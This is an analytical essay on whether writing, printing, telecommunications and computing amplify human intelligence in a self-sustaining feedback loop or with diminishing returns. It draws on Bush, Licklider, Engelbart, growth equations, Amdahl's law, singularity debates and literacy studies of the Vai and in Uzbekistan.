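# Do writing, printing, telecommunications and computing amplify intelligence in a feedback loop, or are the gains damped?

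## What it means for writing, print and computers to amplify intelligence

Intelligence amplification means using tools, notations and methods outside the brain to increase what people can work out, alone or together. For example, someone who cannot divide a seven-digit number in their head can do it with a pencil, decimal notation and the long division they learned at school. The term comes from 1950s cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, but it covers writing and the abacus as well as the computer. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) sorted the means of amplification into artifacts, language, methodology and training, and treated the trained person together with all of these as the system to improve. On that view, the amplifier includes the habits and notations that people develop around a new machine as well as the machine itself.

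The larger question is whether the gains compound. Better tools for handling knowledge help researchers make discoveries, and some of those discoveries lead to better tools. This is a feedback loop, because the output improves the means of producing more of it. Damping is anything that makes each round of improvement yield less further improvement than the round before. In a damped feedback loop, every round can still help the next, but progress can become very slow.

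### Storing, copying, sending, transforming

*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as an external memory, which lets a society keep the answers it has found so that later generations don't have to work them out again. Printing copies what someone has written. The post carries the copies to readers, while the telegraph and the telephone send messages without paper. A computer turns its input into something different, such as a total, a sorted list or the solution of an equation.

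Vannevar Bush, who had directed the American government's wartime research office, surveyed the machinery available to scientists as the war ended. His *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945) gives figures for these operations at that single date. Microfilm could shrink a page twentyfold in each direction and still give a clear image when enlarged, so 400 pages fit in the area of one. Printing a newspaper sheet in a large edition cost a small fraction of a cent. Bush estimated that the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, on film five times finer than any then in use, could be mailed anywhere for a cent. An automatic telephone exchange found one line among a million in a few seconds, and electronic counters registered 100,000 pulses a second.

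These are one man's round numbers, and they can't show a trend because they all belong to about the same year. They do show an imbalance that worried Bush. Storing, copying and sending pages had become very cheap, but finding the right one was still slow. Libraries might hold millions of fine thoughts, he wrote, but a scholar who could get at only one a week by diligent search was unlikely to keep up.

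### Three claims under one name

Talk of amplification mixes three claims that need not all be true. The individual claim is that tools help a person think faster, make fewer mistakes, or work on problems otherwise out of reach. The science claim is that tools speed up research as a whole. The loop claim, the strongest of the three, is that faster science produces better information tools quickly enough to sustain the speed-up.

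Tools can help every researcher and still do little for science, because researchers also have to read each other's work. If a tool lets everyone write twice as many papers, everyone also has twice as many to read. Bush gave the example of Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity went unused for a generation because his publication, though printed and copied, did not reach the few people who could understand and extend it.

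Whether faster science leads to better tools also depends on manufacturing and demand. Leibniz invented a calculating machine with most of the essential features of the keyboard calculators of Bush's day, but building one took more labour than it saved. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, had a sound idea and generous support, but he failed because his machines cost too much to build and maintain. Cheap interchangeable parts later lowered such costs. By 1945 manufacturers were making for thirty cents a radio valve that would have taken a master craftsman months. Businesses wanted adding machines, so industry mass-produced them as soon as it could, whereas machines for higher mathematics had few buyers and stayed rare. Bush also described a case where science seemed about to produce better tools for itself. Physicists had built fast electronic counters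 to count cosmic rays, and he expected future arithmetical machines to be electrical too and to run a hundred times as fast as those of the day.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gives a figure that can be used to construct a case in which the individual claim holds and the loop claim fails. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who turned to computing, tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. To compare six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, he spent several hours converting the data to a common form and then a few seconds seeing the answer. He observed only himself, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate.

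If a project takes 100 hours, 85 of them clerical, and each new generation of tools halves the clerical part but leaves the other 15 hours alone, the total falls to 57.5 hours, then 36.3, then 25.6, then 20.3. Every generation makes the researcher faster, so the individual claim is true throughout. But the gain in speed falls from 74 per cent to 59, then 41, then 26. No tool of this kind can bring the total below 15 hours, which limits the overall speed-up to a little under seven times. This limit holds even if the researcher designs tools for a living and each gain goes straight into the next generation.

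Licklider would have objected to treating the 15 hours as fixed. He wanted computers to help with formulating problems as well as with drudgery, by exposing flaws in a person's reasoning as they worked. If tools can help with formulation, the limit on the gains rises, and much of the disagreement about the loop claim is about whether they can.

Automation may not eliminate the 85 hours of clerical work. Foster (2007), in *Human-Machine Symbiosis, 50 Years On*, found that researchers still did the kind of work Licklider had complained about. Software could process the six speech datasets in seconds, but a researcher might by then have six million objects in incompatible formats, and whenever one step was automated, another became the slow one. DNA microarrays let a biologist make tens of thousands of measurements in the time that one used to take, but the biologist still had to set up experiments,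 store the data and analyse the results, and perhaps spent as much of the day on this work as before.

Foster was writing an essay and did not measure how long anyone spent on drudgery. His example is also ambiguous, because a biologist with the same amount of drudgery and ten thousand times the data may be discovering much more, or hardly any more. To find out which, someone would have to count discoveries rather than hours.

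### Intelligence as selection

Bush's remedy for the unread literature was the memex, an imaginary desk containing a private library on microfilm. Its owner could link any two items with a keystroke, follow the resulting trail years later, and give a friend a copy of it. The memex was mainly a device for selection. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby went further and proposed that intelligence might consist entirely of selection.

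In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) defined an amplifier as a device that takes in a little of something and gives out a lot of it, usually by controlling a supply that comes from elsewhere. A crane driver moves a switch, and coal or oil provides the power to lift the load, so the crane breaks no law of physics. The crane's designer sees only a second source of power, while a man on the quay with a ship to unload sees real amplification. Ashby thought that both were right, and that intelligence might work the same way. Solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones, and many intelligence tests score just this ability. If intellectual power is the power to select, and a small act of selection can set off a large one, then people can amplify intellectual power.

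He measured amplification in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equal alternatives. In a companion article by Ashby (1956), *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, a man chooses between the only two plumbers he knows, which is a selection of one bit. His choice directs a larger selection by his secretary, who finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory. Her selection is 15.6 bits, because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000.

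A thermostat does the same over time. A water bath that needs 100 corrections a day, each up or down, requires 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If building the thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, it does about 36 times that much selection in a year.

Ashby's most quoted comparison is between brainwork and muscle. A workman who produces about a tenth of a horsepower with his own body but controls a thousand has multiplied his strength ten thousand times. A brain-worker with an amplifier of the same ratio would have an IQ of a million. Multiplying IQ means very little, because IQ ranks people against one another, but Ashby's argument does not depend on the comparison. His more useful point is that generating possible answers is easy, since any random process will do it, and that the skill lies in rejecting the wrong ones. By that standard, a technology that multiplies text without helping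 anyone choose among texts does not make the hard part of thinking easier.

Ashby's reasoning implies that the loop is possible. A designer can build a selector that outdoes the designer, that selector can help to make another, and he saw no reason why the stages should stop at two. But the loop claim is about speed, and his reasoning doesn't establish how fast such a chain would advance. One of his illustrations suggests that the speed depends on the method of search. The task is to find a single atom among 10<sup>73</sup>, roughly the number in the visible universe by his estimate. A machine that tests a million atoms a second would need more than 10<sup>57</sup> centuries. A searcher who could find out, once a second, which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one would finish in just over four minutes.

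Halving works only where the set divides into groups that the searcher can accept or reject whole. It works in Bush's telephone exchange because each digit rules out most of the lines. Ashby warned that it fails for a machine in which every part affects every other part, so a designer must try combinations one by one. Scientific literature falls between the two. A library can sort it into classes and subclasses, but Bush complained that each item is then filed in one place, under cumbersome rules, while readers think of it by association with something else.

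Later writers disagreed about how long people would remain part of the amplifier. Licklider conceded that machines alone would eventually do most of the thinking, but he expected people and computers to work in partnership until then, for perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500. Engelbart planned a research programme that would use each gain in effectiveness to pursue the next. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, saw amplification as a route to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought it very likely an easier route than artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He counted every improvement in people's access to information, or in their ability to pass it on, as in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. In the strongest version of the loop claim, he argued that once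 greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, it would create still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale.

He also described how it could fail. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most of his contemporaries believed, hardware might level off before matching them, because engineers could not automate the complex design work that kept hardware improving.

### Where damping might come from, and how to tell

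Such complexity is one of three suspected sources of damping. As literature and data grow, they may cause information overload, in which there is more relevant material than readers can find, read and judge. Engineered systems may become so complex that each further improvement takes more design, testing and coordination than the last. Software bloat, in which a program's use of computing resources grows more than what it does for the user, may use up the gains in hardware, a complaint that engineers call Wirth's law.

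Size alone does not make any of these a form of damping. A large literature is partly a record of success, and a complicated aircraft may be useful enough to justify its complexity. Engelbart asserted that the complexity of humanity's problems was growing faster than its population or its output, but he gave this as a reason to build better tools. Measurement is needed to tell whether the tools are improving faster than the problems are growing.

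Researchers test the claim about individuals with experiments in which they give some participants paper, a calculator or an AI assistant, withhold it from others, and compare the results. A good experiment can establish cause, but an hour-long task cannot show what happens to a science over decades.

The evidence on the science claim is mostly historical. Some cities had a printing press early and others did not, and cuts in postage reached some correspondents before others. Such differences can provide natural experiments, in which real events change conditions for some people or places but not others, so that researchers can compare the two. The comparison between cities is difficult because printers chose where to set up shop, and may have chosen towns that were already growing. Publication records also bear on the claim, because they show where readers' attention goes as the number of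 papers increases.

The claim that these tools amplify intelligence in a feedback loop needs evidence about rates. Economists express it in a growth equation, in which existing knowledge speeds or slows the next discovery. The closest measure is research productivity, the growth in knowledge or performance per unit of research effort. If research productivity falls while tools improve, the tools are not making up for whatever is making discovery harder. Records of aircraft, chip and software projects can show how much of the loss comes from complexity, and timings of old and new programs can show how much of a hardware gain reaches the user. AI laboratories that use AI to build AI offer the most direct view of the loop, because their product and tool are the same kind of thing.

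## Theory: when a feedback loop runs away and when it fades

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out to build a feedback loop. He expected an improvement in any one means of amplifying intelligence to set off a chain of others, because new machines require new methods, which people must be trained to use.

Engelbart's plan had what he called a regenerative feature. Researchers looking for better ways to do intellectual work can use what they find in their own research, which helps them find more. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes this as a special opportunity for people who study augmentation. By contrast, a team that invents a better fertiliser can't use it to get better at chemistry. Engelbart wanted to take the quickest gains first and proposed to begin with computer programming, since programmers would build the later tools.

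### A laboratory that used its own inventions

Engelbart's laboratory began receiving money in 1963, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, and had a staff of 50 at its peak, according to the Computer History Museum. Engelbart (1969) described the work in *Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques*, a report to NASA, one of his sponsors. The group's assignment was to develop tools that would make it better at developing tools. At first everyone shared a single screen, which wasn't enough, so the group spent 18 months building a system with 12 display stations on one time-shared computer. Users pointed with a mouse, which the laboratory had invented in an earlier project, and typed short codes with the other hand on a five-key handset. They put their plans, programs and memos into the computer and used it to write and produce the NASA report, except for the diagrams and photographs.

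A programming system called COPE is a small example of the feedback loop. Its developers translated COPE's own code into the COPE language, and could then debug and extend COPE with its own debugging tools. Any improvement to the debugger made the next one easier, though we can't tell from a list of inventions how much easier.

Engelbart then tried to spread his On-Line System beyond the people who had built it. In 1967 he volunteered to run the information centre of the ARPANET, the computer network that the Pentagon's research agency was planning, hoping that the network's users would adopt the system. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) describes how this failed. The other research groups on the network mostly thought of the centre as a library. They already had simple email programs, so the laboratory's more elaborate mail never spread. Neither did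 its Journal, a permanent store of linked messages and memos. In 1973 Richard Watson, a staff member, admitted in a memo that the laboratory had often seen the network's needs in terms of its own system, and had often put the information service second to its broader aims.

Meanwhile the laboratory was losing the people who sustained the feedback loop. Several veterans left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto in 1970 and 1971. In 1972 Engelbart required everyone to attend weekly discussion groups on personal and organisational development, which brought out resentment of his leadership. The Pentagon agency stopped funding the project in 1974, and the institute sold it to the company Tymshare in 1977. Bardini and Friedewald rely partly on a fictionalised account by Jacques Vallée for the mood inside the laboratory, but they have memos and dates for the rest.

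The group's tools may still have helped it build better tools. But it had designed its system for a team developing complex software, in effect for itself, and people with other work wanted something simpler. The ideas spread mainly through staff who left. Xerox kept the mouse and redesigned the rest for people without special training. A feedback loop can run quickly inside one group and still do little to speed up science if each round of improvement fits the tools more closely to the people who made them.

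### The law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole works as a feedback loop without anyone planning it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two kinds of feedback. People use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next, and a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money and effort, which speeds up its progress again. Kurzweil argues that any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but then a different method takes over and growth continues.

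Kurzweil's best evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in the series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He thought that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would therefore contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Doubling every ten years gives about 14,800 years, but he also believed that the doubling time was shrinking, which would raise the total.

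The plot is impressive, but it shows the price of a tool, and progress in general has no comparable unit. Kurzweil claimed that the first 20 years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth, but he gave no measure that could prove him right or wrong. His two kinds of feedback also need to be separated. The loop claim gains support if computers improved because each engineer had better tools, but if they improved because companies hired more engineers every year, the loop may be weak even though the industry is large.

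### The growth equation

Economists separate the two with an equation. Let A be the stock of knowledge, and hold the research effort fixed. Then

dA/dt = c·A<sup>e</sup>

where dA/dt is the amount of new knowledge per year, c is a constant that sets the pace, and e is the feedback exponent, the power to which existing knowledge enters the rate of discovery. If e is 0, old knowledge neither helps nor hinders, and the same amount of new knowledge arrives every year. If e is above 0, there is feedback. But the growth rate, as a percentage of what people already know, is c·A<sup>e−1</sup>, and this falls as A rises unless e is at least 1.

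If A starts at 1 and c is 0.02, knowledge at first grows by 2 per cent a year whatever the exponent. If e is 0.5, the solution is √A = 1 + 0.01t, where t is the number of years, and A reaches 4 after a century. If e is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest, and A reaches 7.4 in the same time. If e is 1.5, the solution is 1/√A = 1 − 0.01t. The right-hand side falls to zero at year 100, so A grows without limit as t approaches 100.

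| Feedback exponent | A after 50 years | A after 100 years | Years for the first doubling | Years for the second | Years for the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 41 | 59 | 83 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 4 | no finite value | 29 | 21 | 15 |

For the first 50 years the three cases stay fairly close together, and someone with rough data might not be able to tell which one they were in. With e at 1.5, the runaway comes late, with A at 100 in year 90 and 10,000 in year 99. In practice A can't become infinite, so the exponent would have to fall or some resource would have to run short first. Kurzweil's doubling of the rate of progress every ten years is the case e = 1, with c at about 0.07. His claim that the acceleration is accelerating requires stronger feedback.

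Suppose researchers' speed rises as A<sup>a</sup> because tools improve with knowledge, while the work needed for a discovery of a given size rises as A<sup>b</sup> because the remaining problems get harder. The exponent e is then a − b. For example, if quadrupling knowledge makes researchers four times as fast (a = 1) but doubles the work per discovery (b = 0.5), e is 0.5. The better tools outweigh the harder problems, so discoveries come faster every year, but percentage growth still fades.

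Tools raise e only if they keep improving as knowledge grows. An invention that doubles everyone's speed but never improves afterwards raises c instead. Knowledge then reaches each level in half the time, but its growth still fades or runs away as it would have without the invention. A single great invention therefore cannot establish the loop claim.

All this assumes a fixed number of researchers. If the number instead grows by 1 per cent a year and e stays at 0.5, the extra researchers exactly offset the fading, and knowledge grows by a steady 2 per cent a year. In general, the steady growth rate of knowledge is the growth rate of the research workforce divided by 1 − e. After a century A is 7.4, the same as in the case e = 1, but the workforce has grown to 2.7 times its original size. The economist Charles Jones built a growth model around this result in 1995. Smooth exponential progress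 therefore does not prove that a loop is self-sustaining, because a damped loop with a growing workforce produces the same curve. If the workforce stops growing, the growth of knowledge begins to fade. Distinguishing the two cases requires counting the researchers too, which is how economists estimate e.

Michael Kremer, another economist, argued in 1993 that population was part of the loop for most of history, because better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. If the number of people with ideas rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = c·A<sup>e+1</sup>, so an exponent of 0.5 behaves like 1.5 and the loop runs away. This feedback stopped once societies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Kurzweil's second kind of feedback is similar, with investment in place of births, and lasts only as long as investors can keep increasing their spending.

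### Gains that shrink

In the growth equation, A can rise without limit for any fixed value of e, even a negative one, though perhaps very slowly. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that damping can be more severe than this. He was writing about the technological singularity, the idea that a machine able to redesign itself would improve exponentially and leave people far behind. Walsh supposed that a system improves itself for ever, but that each improvement is half the size of the last. If it starts at 100 and first gains 50, it goes from 150 to 175, then 187.5, then 193.75, and never reaches 200. Walsh guessed that machines would surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that their improvement would run away.

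Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that diminishing returns need not add up to a finite total. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number. This is correct, and it shows that shrinking gains need not hit a ceiling. But the series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20, so the gains from a loop that followed it would shrink nearly to nothing.

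If each round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into twice the time the first one took. Yampolskiy's series would grow past any limit within that time, while Walsh's would still stay below 200. Yampolskiy and Walsh chose their series to show what was possible, and both outcomes are possible, but neither of them had measured the size of successive gains.

The writer Ramez Naam tries to derive a ceiling on intelligence from the difficulty of designing a mind. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes his argument at length and attacks it. Naam supposes that the difficulty grows faster than the intelligence of the mind being designed, perhaps with its square. In one version, a designer of intelligence 1 can produce a machine of intelligence 2, which takes four times as much work as a machine of intelligence 1. The new machine can do twice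 as much work as its designer, but the machine it produces is only 1.41 times as intelligent as itself. Successive machines have intelligences of 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching a limit of 4.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that every machine designs its successor from scratch. If each machine instead keeps its predecessors' work and adds to it, the same square law gives the sequence 2, 3.2, 4.4, 5.7, and the steps continue to grow slightly, approaching 1.5. Growth is then steady, with no ceiling and no runaway. In this model, whether designers inherit past work matters more than how clever each one is, and writing and print let people inherit it.

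Branwen raises different objections. Naam's argument draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The theory's discouraging results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people can often settle for a good approximation. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is notoriously hard, yet by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a capable agent can obtain more. These objections also count against Walsh's argument, which included computational complexity among its reasons for doubt, though he had allowed for approximate methods and thought they would meet limits of their own. At most, the objections show that complexity theory does not guarantee a ceiling. Nobody knows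 whether designing a better mind, or a better theory, has good approximations as route planning does.

Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. Machine learning had greatly improved speech recognition, he wrote in 2016, but better speech recognition had not improved machine learning, and people had worked out the better algorithms. Yampolskiy conceded that this was probably the strongest objection. He answered that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. That is true by definition, but it leaves open how much better the next machine would be.

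The philosopher David Chalmers had stated the missing assumption as a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If the time between generations is fixed, the exponent e is 1. The argument about whether machines could redesign themselves is therefore largely about the size of e.

### Measuring progress by its logarithm

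Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the university's technology policy centre (CITP), thought a machine's rate of improvement might fall far short of being proportional to its intelligence. He considered a machine that improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. At a score of 1,000 on some scale, it improves only three times as fast as it did at 10. Its intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, where T is time, barely faster than a straight line. A logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power, so this loop has an exponent only just above zero.

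Felten's evidence came from chess. For more than 30 years, the computing power available to chess programs and the performance of their algorithms both grew exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose roughly linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, then exponential gains in a designer's intelligence would bring only steady gains in its designs. Felten found this very plausible but did not claim to know it. He was arguing against the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

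The chess example is weaker than it looks, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player with a 100-point lead should score about 64 per cent, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program whose rating rises in a straight line is therefore improving exponentially, measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh had made the same point about intelligence in general, that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

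The growth equation also depends on the scale used to measure knowledge. If e is 0.5 when knowledge is measured by A, it becomes 0.75 when knowledge is measured by A squared. Switching to another positive power of A cannot move e from one side of 1 to the other, but taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into linear growth. Anyone who quotes a value for e therefore has to say what A measures. For a feedback loop, the most relevant scale is how quickly a designer can complete the next round of design, which chess ratings, odds and prices do not measure.

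### The part of the work that tools do not reach

A tool may also fail to speed up research because it touches only some of the work. The limit has a name from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If tools make a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose researchers spend half of a project reading, calculating and writing, and the other half waiting for experiments. A tool that doubles the speed of the first half makes the whole project 1.33 times as fast. Speeding up the first half tenfold makes the project 1.82 times as fast, and speeding it up a thousandfold makes it 1.998 times as fast. Even an instantaneous tool would only double the project's speed. The limit of a little under seven for Licklider's 85 clerical hours in every 100 comes from the same calculation, with p at 0.85.

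Amdahl's law makes the exponent e in the growth equation change as tools improve. While the tools are poor, each improvement in them matters, and a may be large. As they get better, the half of the work that they don't speed up takes nearly all of the time, and a falls towards zero. This leaves e close to −b, the drag from harder problems. Research continues at almost twice its old pace for as long as the difficulty stays the same, but new knowledge no longer speeds it up. An exponent estimated in the early years of a technology could therefore be much too high for the later ones.

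The law holds only for a fixed mixture of work, though, and researchers can change the mixture. An engineer with a fast enough computer may simulate a wing and build fewer wind-tunnel models, which moves part of the slow half of the work into the fast half. Researchers may also turn to questions that need fewer experiments. But Foster's microarrays sped up measurement and left biologists with as much preparation and analysis as before. A strong loop would need tools that keep taking on more of the slow parts of research, as well as getting faster at the parts they already do.

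### Harder problems and overloaded readers

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves called the drag from harder problems the "complexity brake". In a passage from their 2011 essay that Walsh quotes, they argued that the more deeply people study natural systems, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They were thinking mainly of the brain and how long it would take to understand cognition well enough to build it. Walsh added that difficulty might grow too fast for even an exponentially improving AI to cope with.

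Kurzweil's law already allowed for a kind of exhaustion, since he expected each method to run out and another to replace it. In a 2011 reply to Allen, he also argued that the brain repeats a much simpler design, which the genome encodes compactly. But a short description can be hard to understand. Yampolskiy, who leans towards expecting a singularity, remarked that people already have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

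Allen and Greaves do not estimate how strong the brake is, but it probably slows some fields more than others. Engineers who could get no further with vacuum tubes could switch to transistors without solving the tubes' remaining problems, but a biologist who finds the cell too complicated cannot switch to a simpler one. Where people must understand something that already exists, b may stay high for a long time. Where they only need some way to do a job, a new method can lower it.

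Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, worried instead that efficient tools cause difficulties of their own. *Complexity and Information Overload in Society* (Heylighen, 2002) starts from the enormous fall in the resources needed to do things. He estimated that a letter on a month's journey by horse moved information at 0.03 bits a second, a telegraph at 3, and the best optical cables at billions, about a 100-billion-fold increase in 200 years. He accepted that such gains lead to further gains, because people can develop, test and communicate new ideas with less effort.

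But friction had been useful. When publishing was expensive, people published less that was worthless. Friction also kept causes and effects local. A billiard ball hit across a rough table may stop before it reaches another, but on a smooth table it sends the others in all directions. Heylighen argued that a society with little friction similarly connects events that used to be unrelated, so people need more information to predict what will happen to them. Harmful loops speed up too. A computer virus whose victims double every day reaches about a thousand machines in ten days and a million in twenty, which leaves time to organise a defence. On a network ten times as fast, it reaches a million in two days.

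Heylighen cites an estimate that a person's working memory can process at most 126 bits a second. By his figures, sending information has become 100 billion times as fast, while people take it in no faster than before. This is an extreme case of Amdahl's law, and it results in information overload.

He thought overload might help explain why computers, which began to enter offices around 1980, had no noticeable effect on productivity statistics until about 1995. He also mentions another explanation, which fits the dates at least as well. Electric power took about 20 years to raise productivity noticeably, and offices may have needed a similar time to learn how to use computers. If overload had been the main obstacle, it should have got worse as email and the web spread after 1995, but that was when the productivity gains appeared.

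Heylighen did not conclude that overload would stop the loop. In a later paper, *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, he wrote that a discovery on the internet could improve lives everywhere within days, but was more likely to disappear under a mass of less relevant material. He expected the web to develop its own remedies. An early one was Google's page ranking, which treats links as votes, so that earlier readers' choices help later readers select. He also calculated that the growth of innovation, if it continued on its existing curve, would reach a singularity around 2040. On this account, overload weakens the loop, and how much depends on whether methods of selection improve as fast as the volume of material grows.

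### Whether people want more computation

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), asked what happens if tools keep improving but people have a limited use for them. He assumed that computer performance would double every two years, a thousandfold increase in twenty. Computers would then either do much the same things as before at almost no cost, or take over more and more of what the economy does. In communications, technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990, once the technology became digital. If the rest of the economy sped up in the same way, growth would soon make ordinary forecasts useless.

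Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose the price halves ten times in twenty years. If the elasticity is 1.5, total spending on computation rises 32-fold. If it is 0.5, spending falls to a thirty-second of what it was, and further improvement in computers contributes almost nothing to growth because people spend so little on them. Spending stays the same only if the elasticity is exactly 1. John Q called this a knife-edge, since the familiar growth of about 3 per cent a year continues only if the elasticity is very close to 1. He judged from computing's share of investment that the elasticity was slightly above 1. It can't stay above 1 for ever, because spending on computation can't exceed total spending.

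With a fixed number of researchers, the growth equation gives steady exponential growth only if the exponent is exactly 1, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. Jones's version avoids this coincidence, because a growing number of researchers gives steady growth at any exponent below 1.

Quiggin suggested a reason why the elasticity might be close to 1, though he said he had not finished working it out. Most problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where each equal gain in accuracy requires several times as much computing as the last. People would then keep buying more computation as it got cheaper, but their forecasts would improve only slightly.

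## Experiments on people who use writing, calculators and AI assistants

People may buy more computation without thinking any better. Whether a tool seems to help people think can depend on when researchers test them, because someone may do much better with the tool and then, once it is taken away, do worse than people who never had it.

Engelbart used "amplification" to mean better performance with the tool, not higher native intelligence. People have often made a stronger claim about writing, arguing that literacy changes the mind itself, so that literate people reason differently even without paper.

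### Does literacy change how people reason?

In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt made the best-known argument of this kind. They argued that people without writing pass on their traditions by talking, and each generation drops or adjusts whatever no longer fits, mostly without noticing, so the old version is seldom around to contradict the new one. Writing preserves the old version, so once the Greeks had written down their myths and genealogies, readers could see that the accounts disagreed. Some wrote down their objections, and later readers criticised those in turn. For instance, Anaximander and Hecataeus drew the first maps of the world, and Herodotus and others corrected them. Thucydides rejected an earlier writer's chronology of early Athens and relied mainly on his own notes and on eyewitnesses. According to Olson's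 summary, Goody and Watt also gave alphabetic writing a dramatic role in the rise of formal logic.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king tells the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful and give them the appearance of wisdom without the substance. Plato made this complaint in a written dialogue, and Goody and Watt thought he was torn between oral and literate ways of thinking. People have since made much the same complaint about search engines and chatbots.

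Cole and Cole (2006) point out in *Rethinking the Goody Myth* that Goody and Watt had said from the beginning that the effects of literacy depended on social conditions. For example, priests might keep books secret, or readers might treat the text as sacred and repeat it word for word. Critics have still often accused Goody of treating literacy as a cause that works by itself. He later agreed that writing was a necessary but not sufficient cause of the changes he described.

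Psychologists can study whether individuals who learn to read start to reason differently. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria did this in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s, in a study he had planned with his colleague Lev Vygotsky. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes five groups of people, none of whom had any higher education. They included illiterate women in remote villages, illiterate peasants who farmed for themselves, women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, and active workers on collective farms. In one task, Luria showed people a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together. Many illiterate villagers refused to leave out the log, since the tools were no use without wood, whereas people with some schooling grouped the tools.

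Luria's groups differed in how they reasoned about categories and in whether they saw optical illusions, according to Spinuzzi (2023), though Kurt Koffka, a psychologist who went on the 1932 expedition, disputed some of the results. The larger problem is that the groups also differed in their work, their outlook and the people they mixed with. Cole (1976), in his foreword to Luria's book on the expeditions, notes that the intense campaign to collectivise farming was overturning the peasants' old way of life at the time. Glozman (2018), in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia*, concludes that Luria proved the influence of "social life and literacy" on logical reasoning, but Luria's comparison can't show how much of the difference came from each.

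### Literacy without school

Most people learn to read at school, so the effects of literacy are hard to separate from those of schooling. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole could separate them by studying the Vai, who live on the north-west coast of Liberia and had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write the script, which they taught each other without schools or professional teachers. Other Vai had been to school, and many couldn't read at all. The fieldwork ran from 1973 to 1978 and was modelled partly on Luria's expedition, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018), a review of Scribner and Cole's 1981 book.

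In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) report that they began by giving questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. They chose tasks on which schooled Liberians had done better in earlier research, along with sorting and verbal reasoning tasks that other psychologists had used as evidence for the effects of literacy. People with more years of schooling again did better. People who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read.

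Scribner and Cole next tested a narrower idea, that literacy makes people better at analysing language. They asked people to distinguish a thing from its name, explain grammatical errors, reason from syllogisms and define words. Vai readers were slightly better at some of these tasks, such as explaining grammatical errors. But a person's score on one task barely predicted their score on another, which suggests that the tasks did not depend on a single general skill.

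After a year the researchers gave up on standard laboratory tasks and watched how the Vai used writing. Vai readers sent and received between one and forty letters a month. They also kept business ledgers and listed the gifts that guests brought to funerals, because the family had to return them later.

A letter has to make sense to someone who isn't there, so Scribner and Cole taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it, without the board, to someone who had never seen it. Each person explained it once face to face and once in a dictated letter. Men who could write Vai gave far more information than men who couldn't, both face to face and in the letter. The men who could write also nearly always began by saying what kind of game it was, as Vai letter-writers begin by saying what the letter is about.

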